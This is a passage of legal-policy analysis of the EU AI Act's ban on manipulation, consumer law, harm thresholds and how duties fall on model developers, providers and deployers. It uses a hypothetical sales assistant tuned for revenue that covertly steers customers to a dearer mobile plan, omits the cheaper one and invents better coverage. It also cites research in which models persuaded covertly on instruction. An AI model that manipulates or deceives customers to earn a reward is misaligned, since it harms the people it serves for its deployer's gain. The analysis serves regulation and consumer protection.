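Despite the word "purposefully", an authority does not have to prove that the provider or deployer intended significant harm. Under Recital 29, it is enough that the harm results from the manipulative practice. The distortion need not be intended either, because Article 5(1)(a) covers an objective "or the effect". As for the technique itself, the European Commission says that a system can use manipulative techniques without any human intending it. The system may pick them up from examples in its training data, or learn them because they earn good feedback, as happened when the simulated users gave a thumbs-up to false booking confirmations.

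Lawmakers had a practical reason not to make the prohibition depend on intention. If it did, a software firm's safest course would be to tune its assistant for revenue and never examine how the assistant earned it.

Manipulative behaviour that is "merely incidental" is exempt if the company has taken suitable precautions where significant harm is reasonably likely. The Commission does not explain what makes behaviour incidental. A workable test would be whether the behaviour recurs because training rewarded it. If an assistant omits the €16 plan in a few scattered conversations, the mistake is incidental. But if it omits the plan much more often after the firm has tuned it for revenue, the omission results from the tuning, even if nobody at the firm expected it.

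### Where lawful persuasion ends

Persuasion remains legal, and under Recital 29, common and legitimate commercial practices such as advertising are not manipulative in themselves. The European Commission describes persuasion as open about its aims, accurate in its information and respectful of people's ability to evaluate it. Persuasion may appeal to emotions as well as reason.

Two of the Commission's examples are close to what sales assistants do. In the first, which it classes as persuasion, a company analyses customers' emotions with their knowledge to give them better support. In the second, which it classes as manipulation, a company secretly infers emotions so that it can offer more expensive products when someone is most likely to buy. A sales assistant that brings up scarcity when a customer is stressed resembles the second example, even though it infers the stress from typed messages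 and the deadline is real.

The Commission also says that persuasion aligns the interests of both sides, while manipulation often benefits the manipulator at the other person's expense. This part of its distinction is harder to apply, because much ordinary selling would not count as persuasion. A clerk may openly praise a plan that suits the shop better than the customer. Who benefits is therefore better treated as evidence than as a requirement.

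The Commission also treats compliance with other laws, including consumer law, as a sign that persuasion is lawful. This helps where consumer law has a specific rule, such as one on disclosing payments. For a new technique the test is circular, because compliance with unfair-practices law itself depends on whether the technique distorts decisions. The company has an advantage in doubtful cases because the Commission wants the prohibitions interpreted narrowly, given the heavy fines they carry.

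### Article 5(1)(b) and vulnerable people

Article 5(1)(b) prohibits AI systems that exploit vulnerabilities due to age, disability or "a specific social or economic situation". The prohibition still requires material distortion and significant harm, but the authority does not have to show that the system appreciably impaired an informed decision. The European Commission reasons that these vulnerabilities already reduce people's capacity to make one.

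Examples of exploitation include a system that advertises predatory financial products to people in poor postcodes and one that targets older people with unnecessary insurance. Temporary situations such as unemployment and heavy debt can count as vulnerabilities. Loneliness and grievances do not, because anyone can experience them, and neither do general clues to income such as someone's phone model or the size of their city. Biased training data that happens to disadvantage poorer customers is not automatically exploitation, but it can become so if the company knows that significant harm is likely and does not correct the system.

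Stress is not on the list, so Article 5(1)(b) does not cover a scarcity message timed to a customer's stress unless the assistant is really responding to something like debt. But the Commission accepts that Article 5(1)(a) can cover exploiting other weaknesses, including loneliness, as a manipulative technique. Cohen objected that the 2021 draft divided the population into vulnerable groups and everyone else, and that objection now has less force. The remaining difference is that an authority must show an impaired decision when the customer is lonely but not when the customer is heavily indebted.

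### The six cases compared

The tests give these answers, which are interpretations and would depend on the facts of a real case. The last column assumes that the technique appreciably impairs decisions.

| Case | Hidden influence | Exploited weakness | Carroll and colleagues' definition | Article 5(1)(a), leaving harm aside |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| True argument | No | No | No | No |
| Unlabelled sponsorship | Yes | Doubtful | Yes | Probably, as deception |
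| Invented scarcity | Only the falsehood is hidden | Yes | Yes | Yes, as deception |
| Well-timed scarcity | Yes, if a hidden method counts | Yes | Yes | Probably, as manipulation |
| Flattery | Usually not | Yes | Only if unnoticed | Rarely |
| Learned steering | Unclear, as nobody tried to hide anything | Probably | Yes | Yes, unless incidental |

Unlabelled sponsorship and invented scarcity are the easiest kinds of influence for a drafter to forbid, despite some disagreement in the table, because EU consumer law already covers them. The 2005 Unfair Commercial Practices Directive treats a practice as misleading if it hides its commercial intent and the context does not reveal it. The directive also bans outright falsely claiming that an offer will be available only for a very limited time in order to rush the buyer.

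A rule against manipulation should not depend only on whether a system exploits a weakness. Most people like compliments, so a rule against exploiting this would make ordinary politeness suspect. Flattery becomes more serious when a system works out who is susceptible and flatters only them. A rule about weaknesses might also allow unlabelled paid recommendations, because trusting an adviser who appears neutral is reasonable.

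Well-timed scarcity is a similar problem of selection. Banning any mention of a true deadline would do more harm than good, because a stressed customer may be glad to hear of it. A better rule would depend on whether the assistant would also mention the deadline to a calm customer interested in the same plan. An assistant that tells only stressed customers is using their stress to sell, rather than simply giving accurate information. An inspector can check this by sending the assistant two sets of messages that differ only in tone.

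The tests differ most clearly on learned steering. A definition that requires an attempt to influence someone may not cover it, because there may be nobody making the attempt. The definition by Carroll and colleagues is based on the system's behaviour, and the AI Act covers effects, so both avoid this problem. Since the mobile-plan example is a case of learned steering, a drafter should follow one of these two and leave the word "attempt" out of the rule.

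### Pressure that people notice

One objection to any rule based on covertness is that it permits open pressure. A chatbot can make the same offer twenty times in an evening without hiding anything, and Cohen notes that software, unlike a human salesperson, never gets tired or discouraged. The experiment by Werner and colleagues also showed that noticing the steering does not fully protect people.

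The usual reply is that other rules cover open pressure. The 2005 directive prohibits aggressive practices, meaning harassment, coercion or undue influence that significantly impairs consumers' freedom of choice and is likely to change their decision. Authorities must consider the timing and persistence of the pressure, any threatening language, and whether the trader knowingly exploited a misfortune. The proposed Digital Fairness Act would keep these rules, according to the European Commission's explanatory memorandum.

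That is a good answer for the chatbot that repeats its offer all evening, and probably for a companion app that makes users feel guilty about leaving. But undue influence requires the trader to use a position of power to apply pressure. An assistant that openly prefers one novel to another applies no pressure, and neither does a companion app that delays a goodbye by making users curious. Recital 29 could in principle cover the companion app's tactic as one that people notice but cannot resist, though only if users also suffer significant harm.

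A rule could cover more kinds of manipulation by treating covertness as only one way to prove it. An authority would need to show either that customers could not reasonably notice the method or that it still worked on those who did. Evidence like Werner and colleagues' would then count against a company, which could use it as a defence under a rule limited to covert influence. The drawback is that the wider rule would also cover some advertising jingles unless it required a clear effect on decisions.

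### The average consumer and the vulnerable one

Whether a technique distorts decisions depends on whose decisions the authority considers. EU consumer law uses the average consumer as its benchmark, someone who is "reasonably well informed and reasonably observant and circumspect", and the European Commission applies a similar one to Article 5(1)(a).

An authority does not have to prove that a given percentage of people fell for a practice, because the "average consumer" benchmark is not statistical. In the mobile-plan example, 160,000 customers would choose the €16 plan without steering, and 110,000 of them (nearly 70%) still choose it with steering, so the phone company would win if "average" meant "most".

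Cohen's deeper objection is that legal standards like the average consumer deliberately ignore individual peculiarities, while a manipulative AI system works by finding them. The Future of Privacy Forum similarly doubts that the average consumer is a helpful guide when a system personalises its messages. The European Commission already accepts that authorities may examine the effect on specific individuals where the average perspective is difficult to apply. But this concession concerns the AI Act, which requires significant harm, and does not change consumer law.

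The Court of Justice has moved partway towards the critics' position. *Compass Banca*, decided in November 2024, concerned a lender that offered unrelated insurance together with personal loans. Hinrichs explains in a note on the case that an Italian court asked whether the average consumer should be seen as more than a perfectly rational economic actor. The Court of Justice answered that constraints such as cognitive biases may impair the average consumer's decisions. It did not accept that the lender's practice was aggressive in all circumstances, so authorities still have to show in each case that a bias made a difference.

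Some organisations want to rewrite the benchmark. BEUC, the European federation of consumer groups, calls for a definition that reflects everyone's potential vulnerability online in its *Checklist Towards the Digital Fairness Act* (2026). According to Conventus Law, the Dutch consumer authority has suggested saying that consumers have "limited time and cognitive bandwidth" and often rely on mental shortcuts. The technology industry association DIGITALEUROPE (2025) objects that a new definition would create vague standards and upset settled law. CERRE's *Towards an EU Consumer Law Fit for the Digital Age* (2026) finds no need for a fundamental change but recommends writing the recent case law into the recitals.

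A more realistic average consumer would be an improvement, but it would not answer Cohen's objection, because the benchmark would still be one imaginary person while the assistant treats each real customer differently. A policy brief from the DSA Observatory (2026) proposes changing the trader's duty instead, by making the exploitation of digital vulnerability a breach of professional diligence. This suits AI systems better because it focuses on what the trader's system does. It would still need a benchmark, though, since the general ban on unfair practices also requires a distorted decision.

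The 2005 directive contains part of a solution, because authorities assess a practice directed at a particular group from the perspective of that group's average member. A drafter could add that a system directs a practice at whoever triggers it. The benchmark would then be the average stressed customer if the assistant mentions the deadline only to stressed customers, or the average member of the most gullible 2% if it flatters only them. The authority would not need to prove that either group is vulnerable in general.

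The directive gives special protection to people made particularly vulnerable by "mental or physical infirmity, age or credulity". Article 5(3) of the proposed Digital Fairness Act would replace infirmity with disability and add any "specific misfortune or circumstance of such gravity as to impair the consumer's judgment", according to the EU Internet Law & Policy Blog. Sibony and colleagues welcome this as recognition that vulnerability can come from personal circumstances and not only from belonging to a category. Domínguez de Olazábal (2026), who works for the digital rights group EDRi, criticises the proposal in *The EU Promises Digital Fairness*. She stresses that exhaustion, money worries or loneliness can change how anyone responds to commercial pressure, and objects that being vulnerable would no longer be enough for special protection.

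Both have a point, because the new wording adds a ground for protection but sets a high threshold for it. According to the blog, the phrase comes from the directive's rules on aggressive practices, where it describes a trader's misconduct, such as exploiting a bereavement. A high threshold makes sense there, but it makes less sense for deciding whose perspective an authority should take, because the authority would have to prove impaired judgment before it could ask whether the practice distorted a decision. A customer who is tired and in a hurry would be unlikely to qualify, although an assistant may be able to detect that state and use it to make a sale.

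Parliament and Council could solve this by dropping the requirement that a circumstance be grave wherever the trader's own system detects or responds to it. Minor cases would still fail, because the authority would have to show that the consumer's decision was distorted. The change would also partly address the industry's complaint about vagueness, because a company can test whether its assistant treats tired customers differently from rested ones, even though it cannot know how every customer feels.

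## Deciding how much economic harm the rule requires

Covert steering costs the phone company's customers €2.4 million a year, but none of them loses more than €48. A rule could depend on the total loss, on each customer's loss, or only on whether the assistant changed people's decisions. Existing laws differ on this, so one law can prohibit steering that another allows.

| Rule | What an authority must show | Mobile-plan example |
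|---|---|---|
| AI Act, Article 5(1)(a) | Significant harm, or a reasonable likelihood of it | Doubtful |
| EU unfair-practices law | A distorted transactional decision, or a likelihood of one | Meets the threshold |
| US unfairness test | Substantial injury that consumers cannot reasonably avoid and that benefits do not outweigh | Probably meets it |
| Outright ban | Only that the trader did what the ban describes | Depends on what the ban describes |

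### Significant harm in the AI Act

Article 5(1)(a) applies only if the distorted decision "causes or is reasonably likely to cause" significant harm to "that person, another person or group of persons". The Act does not define significant harm. In its guidelines, the European Commission accepts that the harm can be purely financial, such as financial loss, financial exclusion and economic instability. Its example is a chatbot that offers fraudulent products. The prohibited practices also include AI-enabled dark patterns that manipulate users into "substantial financial commitments", according to BusinessWorld's *EU lays out guidelines on misuse of AI*. A two-year contract at €20 a month commits a customer to €480, which might qualify. But a customer who would otherwise have signed the €16 contract is only €96 worse off.

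The guidelines set no minimum sum. They tell authorities to consider how severe the harm is, whether it accumulates, whether it can be reversed, how many people it affects and how vulnerable those people are. Several of these factors count against the phone company, because it has 50,000 victims, the loss recurs every month, and people who don't know about a loss won't reverse it. But the guidelines also require the effects on individuals to be "always material and significant in each case". If that requirement is taken literally, a €48 loss would fail the test even if a million people suffered it.

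An authority could counter that Article 5(1)(a) of the Act mentions harm to a group, and so treat the steered customers as a group that has lost €2.4 million. This might succeed, because the guidelines do not bind the courts. The argument would be harder to make under Article 5(1)(b), which covers the exploitation of age, disability or economic hardship, because that provision mentions only harm to "that person or another person". This is odd, since these customers need more protection. The Commission partly makes up for it by accepting that a smaller harm can be significant for someone vulnerable.

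Losses can also add up for one household. Recital 29 of the Act includes harms that accumulate over time, and the guidelines refer to the cumulative effects of several actions. If the software firm sells the same assistant to a phone company, an insurer, an energy supplier and a broadband company, and each overcharges the same household by €48 a year, the household loses €192 a year through one firm's product. An authority would then have a better case against that firm, as the provider, than against any of the deployers, particularly if the firm could have foreseen the effects of tuning the assistant for revenue.

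### How the AI Act relies on consumer law

Losses too small to meet the Act's high threshold are still regulated. Recital 29 describes the Act's prohibition as complementary to the Unfair Commercial Practices Directive, under which unfair practices that cause consumers economic or financial harm are "prohibited under all circumstances", whether or not they use AI.

That phrase means that the directive applies whatever technology a trader uses. It doesn't mean that every unfair practice is banned outright, so an authority must still prove what the directive requires, usually a distorted decision. A company can't defend itself by showing that its system falls below the AI Act's threshold. The European Commission says that companies may not use the Act's prohibitions, or the exceptions to them, to justify breaking other EU laws.

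### Distorted decisions in EU consumer law

The directive's general ban applies only if a practice breaches professional diligence and "materially distorts or is likely to materially distort the economic behaviour" of the average consumer, leading to a decision "that he would not have taken otherwise". The rules on misleading and aggressive practices also depend on a changed decision.

The rule does not require a loss. In *UPC Magyarország* (2015), a Hungarian cable company gave a customer the wrong end date for a billing period. He timed his cancellation accordingly and had to pay about €18 for service he didn't want. The Court of Justice held that it didn't matter that the mistake had happened only once and affected only one person.

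The phone company would be in a much weaker position than the cable company. If 45% of customers choose the €20 plan with steering and 20% choose it without, that is strong evidence that the assistant changes decisions. The steering could be unfair even if both plans cost the same. When researchers steered readers from one Murakami novel to another, the readers may have lost nothing, but their choice still changed.

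Under the general ban in unfair-practices law, a practice must be capable of influencing the average consumer's decision, and that influence must appreciably impair the consumer's ability to make an informed decision. A good argument for a useful plan does not impair that ability. The Future of Privacy Forum's summary includes only the first requirement, which makes the test sound slightly easier to meet than it is.

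### Substantial injury in the United States

Section 5 of the FTC Act falls between the two EU thresholds. Since 1994, the FTC has been able to call a practice unfair under Section 5 only if it "causes or is likely to cause substantial injury to consumers". The injury must also be "not reasonably avoidable by consumers themselves and not outweighed by countervailing benefits" to consumers or competition.

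Unlike the AI Act guidelines, US practice clearly allows small losses to be added together. Under the FTC's 1980 policy statement on unfairness, a small harm to a large number of people can be substantial. The agency applied this to Orkin, a pest-control company that had promised customers a fixed annual fee and then raised it on about 207,000 contracts. The increase brought in more than $7 million over four years, or roughly $35 per contract. In 1988 a federal appeals court agreed that the injury was substantial. The mobile-plan example involves fewer people but a larger loss for each, so it should pass this part of the test.

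Whether customers could reasonably have avoided the harm is harder to judge. The phone company would again argue that any customer can compare the plans on its website in a minute. US courts ask whether consumers had reason to expect the harm and a practical way to avoid it. Customers who don't notice the steering have no reason to look for a cheaper plan. The FTC would have more trouble showing that the harm was not reasonably avoidable if customers noticed the steering but still followed it.

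When the FTC weighs benefits, it should compare the assistant with the same assistant without the steering. The phone company will probably say that the assistant answers questions at midnight and saves people a trip to the shop. A neutral assistant would do that too, so the steering adds nothing for customers when the plans are identical. If the €20 plan offered better roaming, some customers would benefit, and the FTC would have to subtract that benefit from the harm.

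The FTC doesn't have to meet the injury test if it can show deception, which is a claim or omission that is likely to mislead reasonable consumers and matters to their choice. An assistant that calls the €20 plan "our best option for you" might be deceptive, but deception would be harder to show if the assistant only never mentions the €16 plan.

### Rules that require no proof of harm

According to Domínguez de Olazábal, the proposed Digital Fairness Act would ban ten dark patterns outright, including fake notifications and repeated attempts to make people reverse their decisions. She argues that existing law often forbids such designs already, but that they have spread because regulators must prove unfairness through a complicated assessment each time. An outright ban would remove the need for that assessment.

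These examples do not include an assistant that leaves out a cheaper plan. To forbid that outright, a drafter has to define the conduct precisely, for instance as recommending a plan without mentioning a cheaper one on identical terms. The phone company would then break the rule the first time its assistant did this, even if the customer went on to buy the €16 plan.

The EU Internet Law & Policy Blog explains that Article 5(4)(c) extends this approach beyond the list by making any breach of Chapter III unfair in itself. An authority that had proved the breach would not also have to prove that the trader lacked professional diligence or distorted anyone's decision.

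How much this would help depends on the article, because some articles in the chapter have their own thresholds. Article 10 forbids traders to run an online interface "in a manner that is likely to deceive or manipulate consumers". It also forbids interfaces likely "to otherwise materially distort" consumers' economic behaviour. The word "otherwise" implies that deception and manipulation are themselves forms of material distortion. A court could therefore require evidence of likely distortion before finding a breach of Article 10, and the authority would avoid only the need to prove a breach of professional diligence.

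Article 13 goes further by including a harm test. It restricts personalised pricing based on profiling only if the trader is reasonably certain that it is dealing with a minor or a vulnerable person, and the pricing is "reasonably likely to cause harm" to that consumer. The harm need not be "significant", so €48 could be enough. Even so, the rule would require proof of probable harm for a practice that the proposal calls unfair in itself.

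### Calculating the loss

An authority that has to prove harm needs to know what customers would have chosen without the steering. For a simple choice between two plans, the total loss is

L = N × (s₁ − s₀) × (d − v)

where N is the number of customers, s₁ is the share who choose the expensive plan with steering, s₀ is the share who choose it without, d is the price difference over a year, and v is what the steered customers gain from any extra features. In the example, 200,000 × 0.25 × €48 gives €2.4 million, because identical plans make v zero. If the expensive plan had extra data that those customers valued at €18 a year, the loss would fall to €1.5 million.

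s₀, the share of customers who would overpay without steering, is the number most open to dispute. An authority that set it at zero would calculate a loss of €4.32 million, because it would include the 40,000 customers who would overpay anyway.

The most reliable way to find s₀ is to randomly assign customers to the tuned assistant or a neutral one. If each version served 2,000 customers and produced the shares in the example, the estimated effect would be 25 percentage points, with a 95% confidence interval of about 22 to 28. The annual loss would then be roughly €2.1 million to €2.7 million. This estimate is precise enough for most legal purposes, and a phone company of this size could collect the data in about a week.

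The two sides will argue about what counts as neutral. In the eBook experiment, the effect of persuasion was 34 points compared with the neutral chatbot and 39 points compared with the search page. The search page is the right comparison only if the complaint is about replacing search with a chatbot. For the phone company, a neutral assistant would state both prices and give the same reasons for and against each plan.

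If a random test is impossible, an authority can compare sales before and after the software firm tuned the assistant. This gives a wrong answer if something else changed at the same time, such as the company's advertising. The authority can correct for this using sales in the company's shops, where no assistant is involved. If the share choosing the €20 plan rose by 25 points online and by 3 points in the shops, the best estimate of the assistant's effect is 22 points, or €2.1 million. This assumes that online and shop customers would have reacted alike to the advertising, which the authority should check against earlier months.

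A net figure can also include gains that offset other customers' losses. Suppose the assistant moves 60,000 customers to the expensive plan and 10,000 others to the cheap one. The difference is still 50,000 and the net loss is still €2.4 million, but 60,000 people are worse off by €2.88 million in total. The US test might allow the company to count the 10,000 customers' savings in its favour. A drafter who doesn't want one customer's saving to excuse another's loss should say so in the rule.

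### Lost time and continued use

Economic harm also includes lost time, though a rule should not treat every minute spent in an app as a loss. The clearest cases are the time people spend undoing a choice and the time a system keeps them after they have said they want to leave. A US federal appeals court accepted the first kind in *FTC v. Neovi* (2010), a case about unauthorised cheques, when it counted the time and trouble consumers spent getting their money back as part of their injury.

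The AI companion's hook is an example of the second kind. It kept people for 82 seconds longer than a polite goodbye did, and at an arbitrary €10 an hour, that time is worth 23 cents. An app that used the hook in a million conversations a year would take nearly 23,000 hours of users' time, worth about €228,000, but no user could show significant harm from a single goodbye.

Under consumer law, an authority doesn't need to put a price on those seconds if staying is itself a transactional decision, as it would be under Article 3(3) of the proposed Digital Fairness Act. The economic reason, according to Domínguez de Olazábal, is that businesses increasingly profit from keeping people engaged even when they buy nothing. More attention brings in more advertising revenue and personal data. A test limited to purchases would leave out many free services, even though manipulating their users is profitable.

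According to Sibony and colleagues, the article consolidates earlier interpretations of the directive. In *Trento Sviluppo* (2013), the Court of Justice held that the decision to enter a shop counts because it is directly related to the decision to buy. In its 2021 guidance on the directive, the European Commission applied the same idea to the decision to keep scrolling through a feed. If the new definition is not adopted, an authority can still use these arguments, but it will have to defend them in each case.

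A drawback of the definition is that nearly everything in an app affects how long people stay, including a better search function or a funnier chatbot. Other parts of the test therefore have to separate good products from manipulative ones. The chatbot that delays a goodbye is a reasonable target because most of the users who stayed had repeated that they wanted to leave, unlike people who keep talking because they enjoy the conversation.

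The proposal is less strict about addictive features. According to Domínguez de Olazábal, Article 17 covers autoplay, endless scrolling and certain AI interactions, but mostly requires companies to offer an off switch. She asks whether a feature with an off switch could still be unlawful under the general rules. Lawmakers should answer yes, because otherwise a company could defend a chatbot's manipulative goodbye by pointing to a setting that few users open.

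### What unfair practices cost EU consumers

Two estimates dominate the European debate. Unfair digital practices caused consumers "at least €7.9 billion in annual financial harm", according to BEUC's *Towards the Digital Fairness Act* (2026), citing the Commission's 2024 review of consumer law. Domínguez de Olazábal reports that, according to its impact assessment, the new proposal could prevent €13.7 billion of harm a year. The two figures do not appear to measure the same thing, since preventable harm cannot exceed total harm.

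The €7.9 billion and €13.7 billion figures measure different things, so dividing or subtracting them produces nothing meaningful. The €7.9 billion is a minimum estimate of the money people have already lost. The €13.7 billion is a forecast of the maximum difference between consumers' losses with and without the new rules, including the value of their time. It covers the parallel reform of enforcement as well as the Digital Fairness Act, according to Xinhua's *EU proposes stronger online consumer protections, direct fining powers* (2026).

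Neither is an estimate of what AI steering costs. The 2024 review stopped at 2023, when few shops had conversational assistants, and the forecast covers everything from subscription traps to in-game currencies. Researchers usually estimate consumer losses by asking a sample of people whether they had a problem and what it cost them, then scaling up the answers to the whole population. This method works for an unwanted subscription but would miss the mobile-plan example almost completely, because the 50,000 customers would say they had no problem.

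The figures do show that small losses can add up to large ones. Divided among the EU's roughly 450 million people, €7.9 billion is about €18 each and €13.7 billion is about €30. Some people lost thousands and many lost nothing, but both averages are well below the €48 that seems too small for the AI Act.

### How high the threshold should be

Businesses have a reasonable case for a high threshold. The AI Act allows fines of up to €35 million or 7% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher, which is why the European Commission reads the prohibitions narrowly. A company should not risk such a penalty because its assistant praised a coffee machine slightly too strongly. The small-business association SMEunited similarly argues against the proposed Digital Fairness Act, saying that new and overlapping requirements create legal uncertainty and compliance costs for small firms.

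But a high threshold does not necessarily make the law more certain, because certainty depends on how exactly the rule describes the conduct or the sum. No company can look up whether a loss of €48 or €480 is "significant", and the Future of Privacy Forum finds some of the AI Act's conditions highly subjective. An outright ban on a precisely described practice is the easiest rule to follow, even though it requires no harm.

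Testing whether a practice impairs informed decisions would also protect ordinary marketing better than a high harm threshold. Advertising stays lawful mainly because it does not appreciably impair an informed decision, whether it costs its audience €5 or €500. Industry groups seem able to accept such a test. DIGITALEUROPE argues that a new act is unnecessary because current law already addresses manipulative design and false urgency, and the main consumer law that does so requires no minimum loss.

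The argument for a low threshold is strongest for automated systems. A dishonest salesman can overcharge only the customers he talks to, while an assistant can take a small amount from every customer. Few people will complain about losing €48, even if they notice, so the company keeps nearly all of the money. The software firm could also train the assistant to maximise revenue while staying under any fixed limit per customer. If the rule applied only to losses above €100, taking €99 from each customer would be the most profitable legal strategy.

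A limit on the total loss avoids this problem and is less strict on small traders. A shop that steered its 500 customers in the same way would cause a loss of €6,000 a year, compared with the phone company's €2.4 million. But if the software firm supplies a thousand such shops, its product causes a loss of €6 million a year. A provider's total should therefore include the losses from all the businesses that use its system. Otherwise, a provider could stay below the limit by selling only to small businesses.

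A drafter can set different thresholds for different purposes. A likely distortion of consumers' decisions should be enough for an order to stop the steering, since the phone company loses only revenue it had no right to. Requiring significant harm makes sense for the largest fines, provided that the text says "to consumers individually or taken together". That wording would settle the question the AI Act's guidelines leave open, and the phone company's €2.4 million would count.

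## Dividing duties between model developers, system providers and the businesses that use them

The model developer, the software firm that provides the assistant, and the phone company that deploys it all contribute to every conversation about the €16 and €20 plans. Customers lose the same €2.4 million whichever business is at fault, but a duty prevents a loss only if the business that bears it can find and correct the fault. A drafter therefore has to start by identifying what went wrong.

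### Three causes of the same loss

In one version of the example, the model deceives customers without being asked to. Its training has taught it to sound confident, and it tells them that the €20 plan has better coverage, although both plans use the same network. The model developer may know from its own tests that the model invents comparisons, but the developer has never seen these two plans. The software firm could catch the error by checking answers against the plan data, and the phone company could do so by reading transcripts.

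In another version, the software firm rewards the assistant for upselling. The firm knows what it rewarded, but perhaps not how the assistant earns the reward. The phone company sees an extra €200,000 a month from plans it has not changed. It should ask why, but a sales manager is more likely to welcome the increase. The model developer sees nothing unless the firm tunes the model on the developer's platform.

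The phone company might instead tell the assistant to push the €20 plan and to mention the €16 plan only when customers ask. The software firm could find that instruction in the settings of its own product. The model developer could train its model to refuse, but developers have not done this reliably. In the eBook experiment, leading models followed instructions to persuade people and to hide that they were doing so.

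| Cause | Who knew or could easily find out | Who could best prevent it | Who is most exposed under EU law |
|---|---|---|---|
| The model invents better coverage | The model developer knew the habit, and the software firm could find the error | Software firm | Phone company |
| The software firm rewards upselling | Software firm | Software firm | Phone company, and the software firm if the harm is significant |
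| The phone company orders the steering | Phone company | Phone company | Phone company |

The phone company is exposed in all three cases, although it is the best placed to prevent the loss in only one.

### Why consumer law reaches the phone company first

A trader cannot escape liability for a false claim by blaming its supplier. In *CHS Tour Services* (2013), an Austrian travel agency advertised that certain hotels were available only through it on particular dates. The hotels had promised this in their contracts but broke the promise without the agency's knowledge. The Court of Justice held that a misleading practice is unfair even if the trader met professional diligence requirements. The phone company would therefore be liable for the invented coverage even if it chose the software firm carefully.

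The law is less strict about leaving out the €16 plan than about a false statement. An authority could call the missing plan a misleading omission and, as with a false statement, would not have to prove carelessness. But it would have to persuade a court that customers need to know the price of one plan to make an informed decision about another. If that failed, it would have to use the general ban, which requires a breach of professional diligence, and the phone company could reply that it questioned its supplier and read a sample of transcripts.

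Consumer law may also apply to the software firm. The 2005 directive's definition of a trader includes anyone acting "in the name of or on behalf of" a trader, and the assistant speaks to customers in the phone company's name. This argument is strong if the firm runs the assistant on its own servers and earns a commission on each sale, but weak if it sold the assistant as a tool for the phone company to run.

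### What the AI Act forbids to each of them

Article 5 of the AI Act forbids placing a manipulative AI system on the market, putting it into service, or using it. The software firm places the assistant on the market by selling it to phone companies and insurers, and the phone company uses it. The Future of Privacy Forum explains that the ban applies to both providers and deployers, "each within their own responsibilities". The model developer supplies a model, not an AI system, so Article 5 does not apply to it unless it also offers a finished product such as ChatGPT.

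The European Commission's guidelines on Article 5 divide responsibilities between providers and deployers. Deployers must not use a system in a prohibited way or bypass its safeguards. Providers must not release a system that is reasonably likely to behave in a prohibited way, or that deployers are reasonably likely to use that way. The Commission expects providers of general-purpose systems to build in safeguards against foreseeable misuse where these are feasible and proportionate. It also expects them to rule out prohibited uses in their contracts and to tell deployers how to supervise the system.

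The software firm could hardly call an instruction to push the more expensive plan unforeseeable, since businesses buy sales software to sell more. But it can feasibly prevent less than it can foresee. It can scan its clients' settings for instructions to conceal a product, but the scan would miss a phone company that never uploads the €16 plan, because that company gives no such instruction and its product list looks complete to the firm.

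Under Recital 29 of the Act, authorities may be unable to assume an intention to distort behaviour if the distortion comes from factors outside the system that the provider or deployer could not reasonably foresee or mitigate. This would help the software firm if a client hid a plan from it, but not if the distortion came from a reward that the firm chose itself.

The Act's wording leaves a gap for systems that keep learning. The Act defines placing on the market as the "first making available" of a system in the EU, so a firm that sells a neutral assistant in January and tunes it for revenue in June can argue that it placed only the neutral version on the market. An authority would answer that the June version is a different system, or that the firm has put it into service. A drafter can avoid the dispute by adding "or update" to the list of forbidden acts. Calling the revenue-tuned version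 a pilot would not exempt the firm if it tests that version on real customers, because the Act's exemption for testing before release excludes real-world conditions.

### When a deployer becomes a provider

Under Article 25, a phone company can rewrite every instruction in its supplier's sales assistant and remain a deployer. A deployer becomes a provider only if it puts its own name on a high-risk system, substantially modifies one, or changes the purpose of another system so that it becomes high-risk. The high-risk category covers uses such as recruitment and credit scoring, but not an assistant that sells mobile plans.

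The business would become a provider if it used the same assistant to decide which customers are creditworthy enough to buy a handset in instalments. The original provider would then have to cooperate and hand over technical information, unless it had clearly ruled out turning its system into a high-risk one. Article 25 therefore moves duties when the system's risk category changes, and covert steering doesn't change that category.

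The basic definition of a provider may cover more deployers than Article 25 does. A business that has a system developed and puts it into service under its own name is a provider from the start, even if the system is for its own use. A phone company that commissions an assistant and puts its brand on it is therefore probably a provider. Adding a logo to a ready-made assistant probably doesn't make a company a provider, because Article 25 covers relabelling separately and only for high-risk systems.

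This makes a company's duties depend on a branding decision that doesn't affect whether the assistant steers anyone. It would be better to give the duty to whoever sets the assistant's goal. The software firm does so when it chooses the reward, and the phone company does so when it writes the instruction. If the firm offers a setting called "maximise revenue" and the phone company switches it on, both have set the goal and should answer for it.

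The Court of Justice reasoned similarly about online platforms in a ruling of 16 June 2026 on the exemption that protects hosting services from liability for what users upload. Morrison Foerster reports that the Court treated knowledge and control as separate reasons for losing the exemption. A service can have control without knowing about a particular illegal item, for instance if it sets the parameters that decide what users see. The distinction also suits sales assistants well, although the ruling does not apply to them. By setting the assistant's reward, a firm controls which plans customers hear about, even if nobody at the firm has noticed that one is missing.

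### What the Digital Omnibus changed

The Omnibus did not change the wording of the ban on manipulation in Article 5(1)(a), according to Osborne Clarke's marked-up copy of the Act, *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026). The best-known change, described in Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026), postpones duties for many high-risk systems to 2027 and 2028, but this does not affect an ordinary AI sales assistant.

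The Omnibus changed a different part of Article 5 in a way that is more useful to drafters, by banning systems that generate child sexual abuse material or sexual images of identifiable people without their consent. According to Abreu Advogados' *Digital Omnibus Regulation on AI* (2026), these bans have applied since 2 December 2026. A new paragraph 1a, which covers only these bans, sets separate tests for providers and deployers. A provider breaks the rule if the system is intended to generate such material, or if the material is a "reasonably foreseeable and reproducible outcome" of the design or training and the system lacks reasonable and adequate safeguards. Those safeguards must also correct misuse that people observe or report. A deployer breaks the rule only if it uses the system to generate such material.

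The provider's half would work well for manipulation. Learned steering is reproducible, because the assistant will omit the €16 plan again under the same conditions, and research has made it foreseeable. The duty to correct reported problems would also cover what happens after the sale. But the deployer's half would be a mistake, because a phone company that earns €200,000 a month from steering it never ordered has no manipulative purpose and could keep the assistant running after customers complained. The deployer's test should also cover a business that had clear signs of steering and kept using the assistant.

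Two smaller changes affect how much a phone company can be expected to notice. Providers and deployers used to have to ensure, to their best extent, that staff understood AI well enough for their work. Now they must only take measures to support that understanding, and need not guarantee any particular level. The transparency duties in Article 50 were not postponed and have applied since 2 August 2026, according to the law firm COBALT. One requires providers to make sure people know they are talking to an AI system. Customers still do not learn from this that the assistant earns a reward when they choose the €20 plan.

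Orrick also lists a larger enforcement role for the AI Office, the part of the Commission that supervises general-purpose models. Under the Commission's original proposal for the Omnibus, the Office would have had sole charge of systems whose provider also developed the underlying model. That description fits ChatGPT but not the phone company's assistant, because the software firm rents its model from another company.

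### Model developers and the Code of Practice

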